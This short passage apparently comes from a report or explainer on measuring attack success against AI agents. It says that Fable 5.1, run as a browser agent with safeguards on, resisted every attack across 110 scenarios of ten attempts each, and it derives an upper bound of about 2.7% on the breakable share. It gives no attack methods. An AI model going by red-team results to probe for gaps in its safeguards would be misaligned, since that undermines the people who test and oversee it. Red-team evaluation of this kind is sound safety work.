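Finally, a curve adds nothing when no attack succeeds, and the useful figure is then an upper limit on the success rate. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 as a browser agent in 110 scenarios, with ten attempts at each and its strongest safeguards on, and every attack failed. If the scenarios were a random sample, the true share of scenarios that these attacks could break within ten attempts would be below about 2.7%, at the 95% confidence level.
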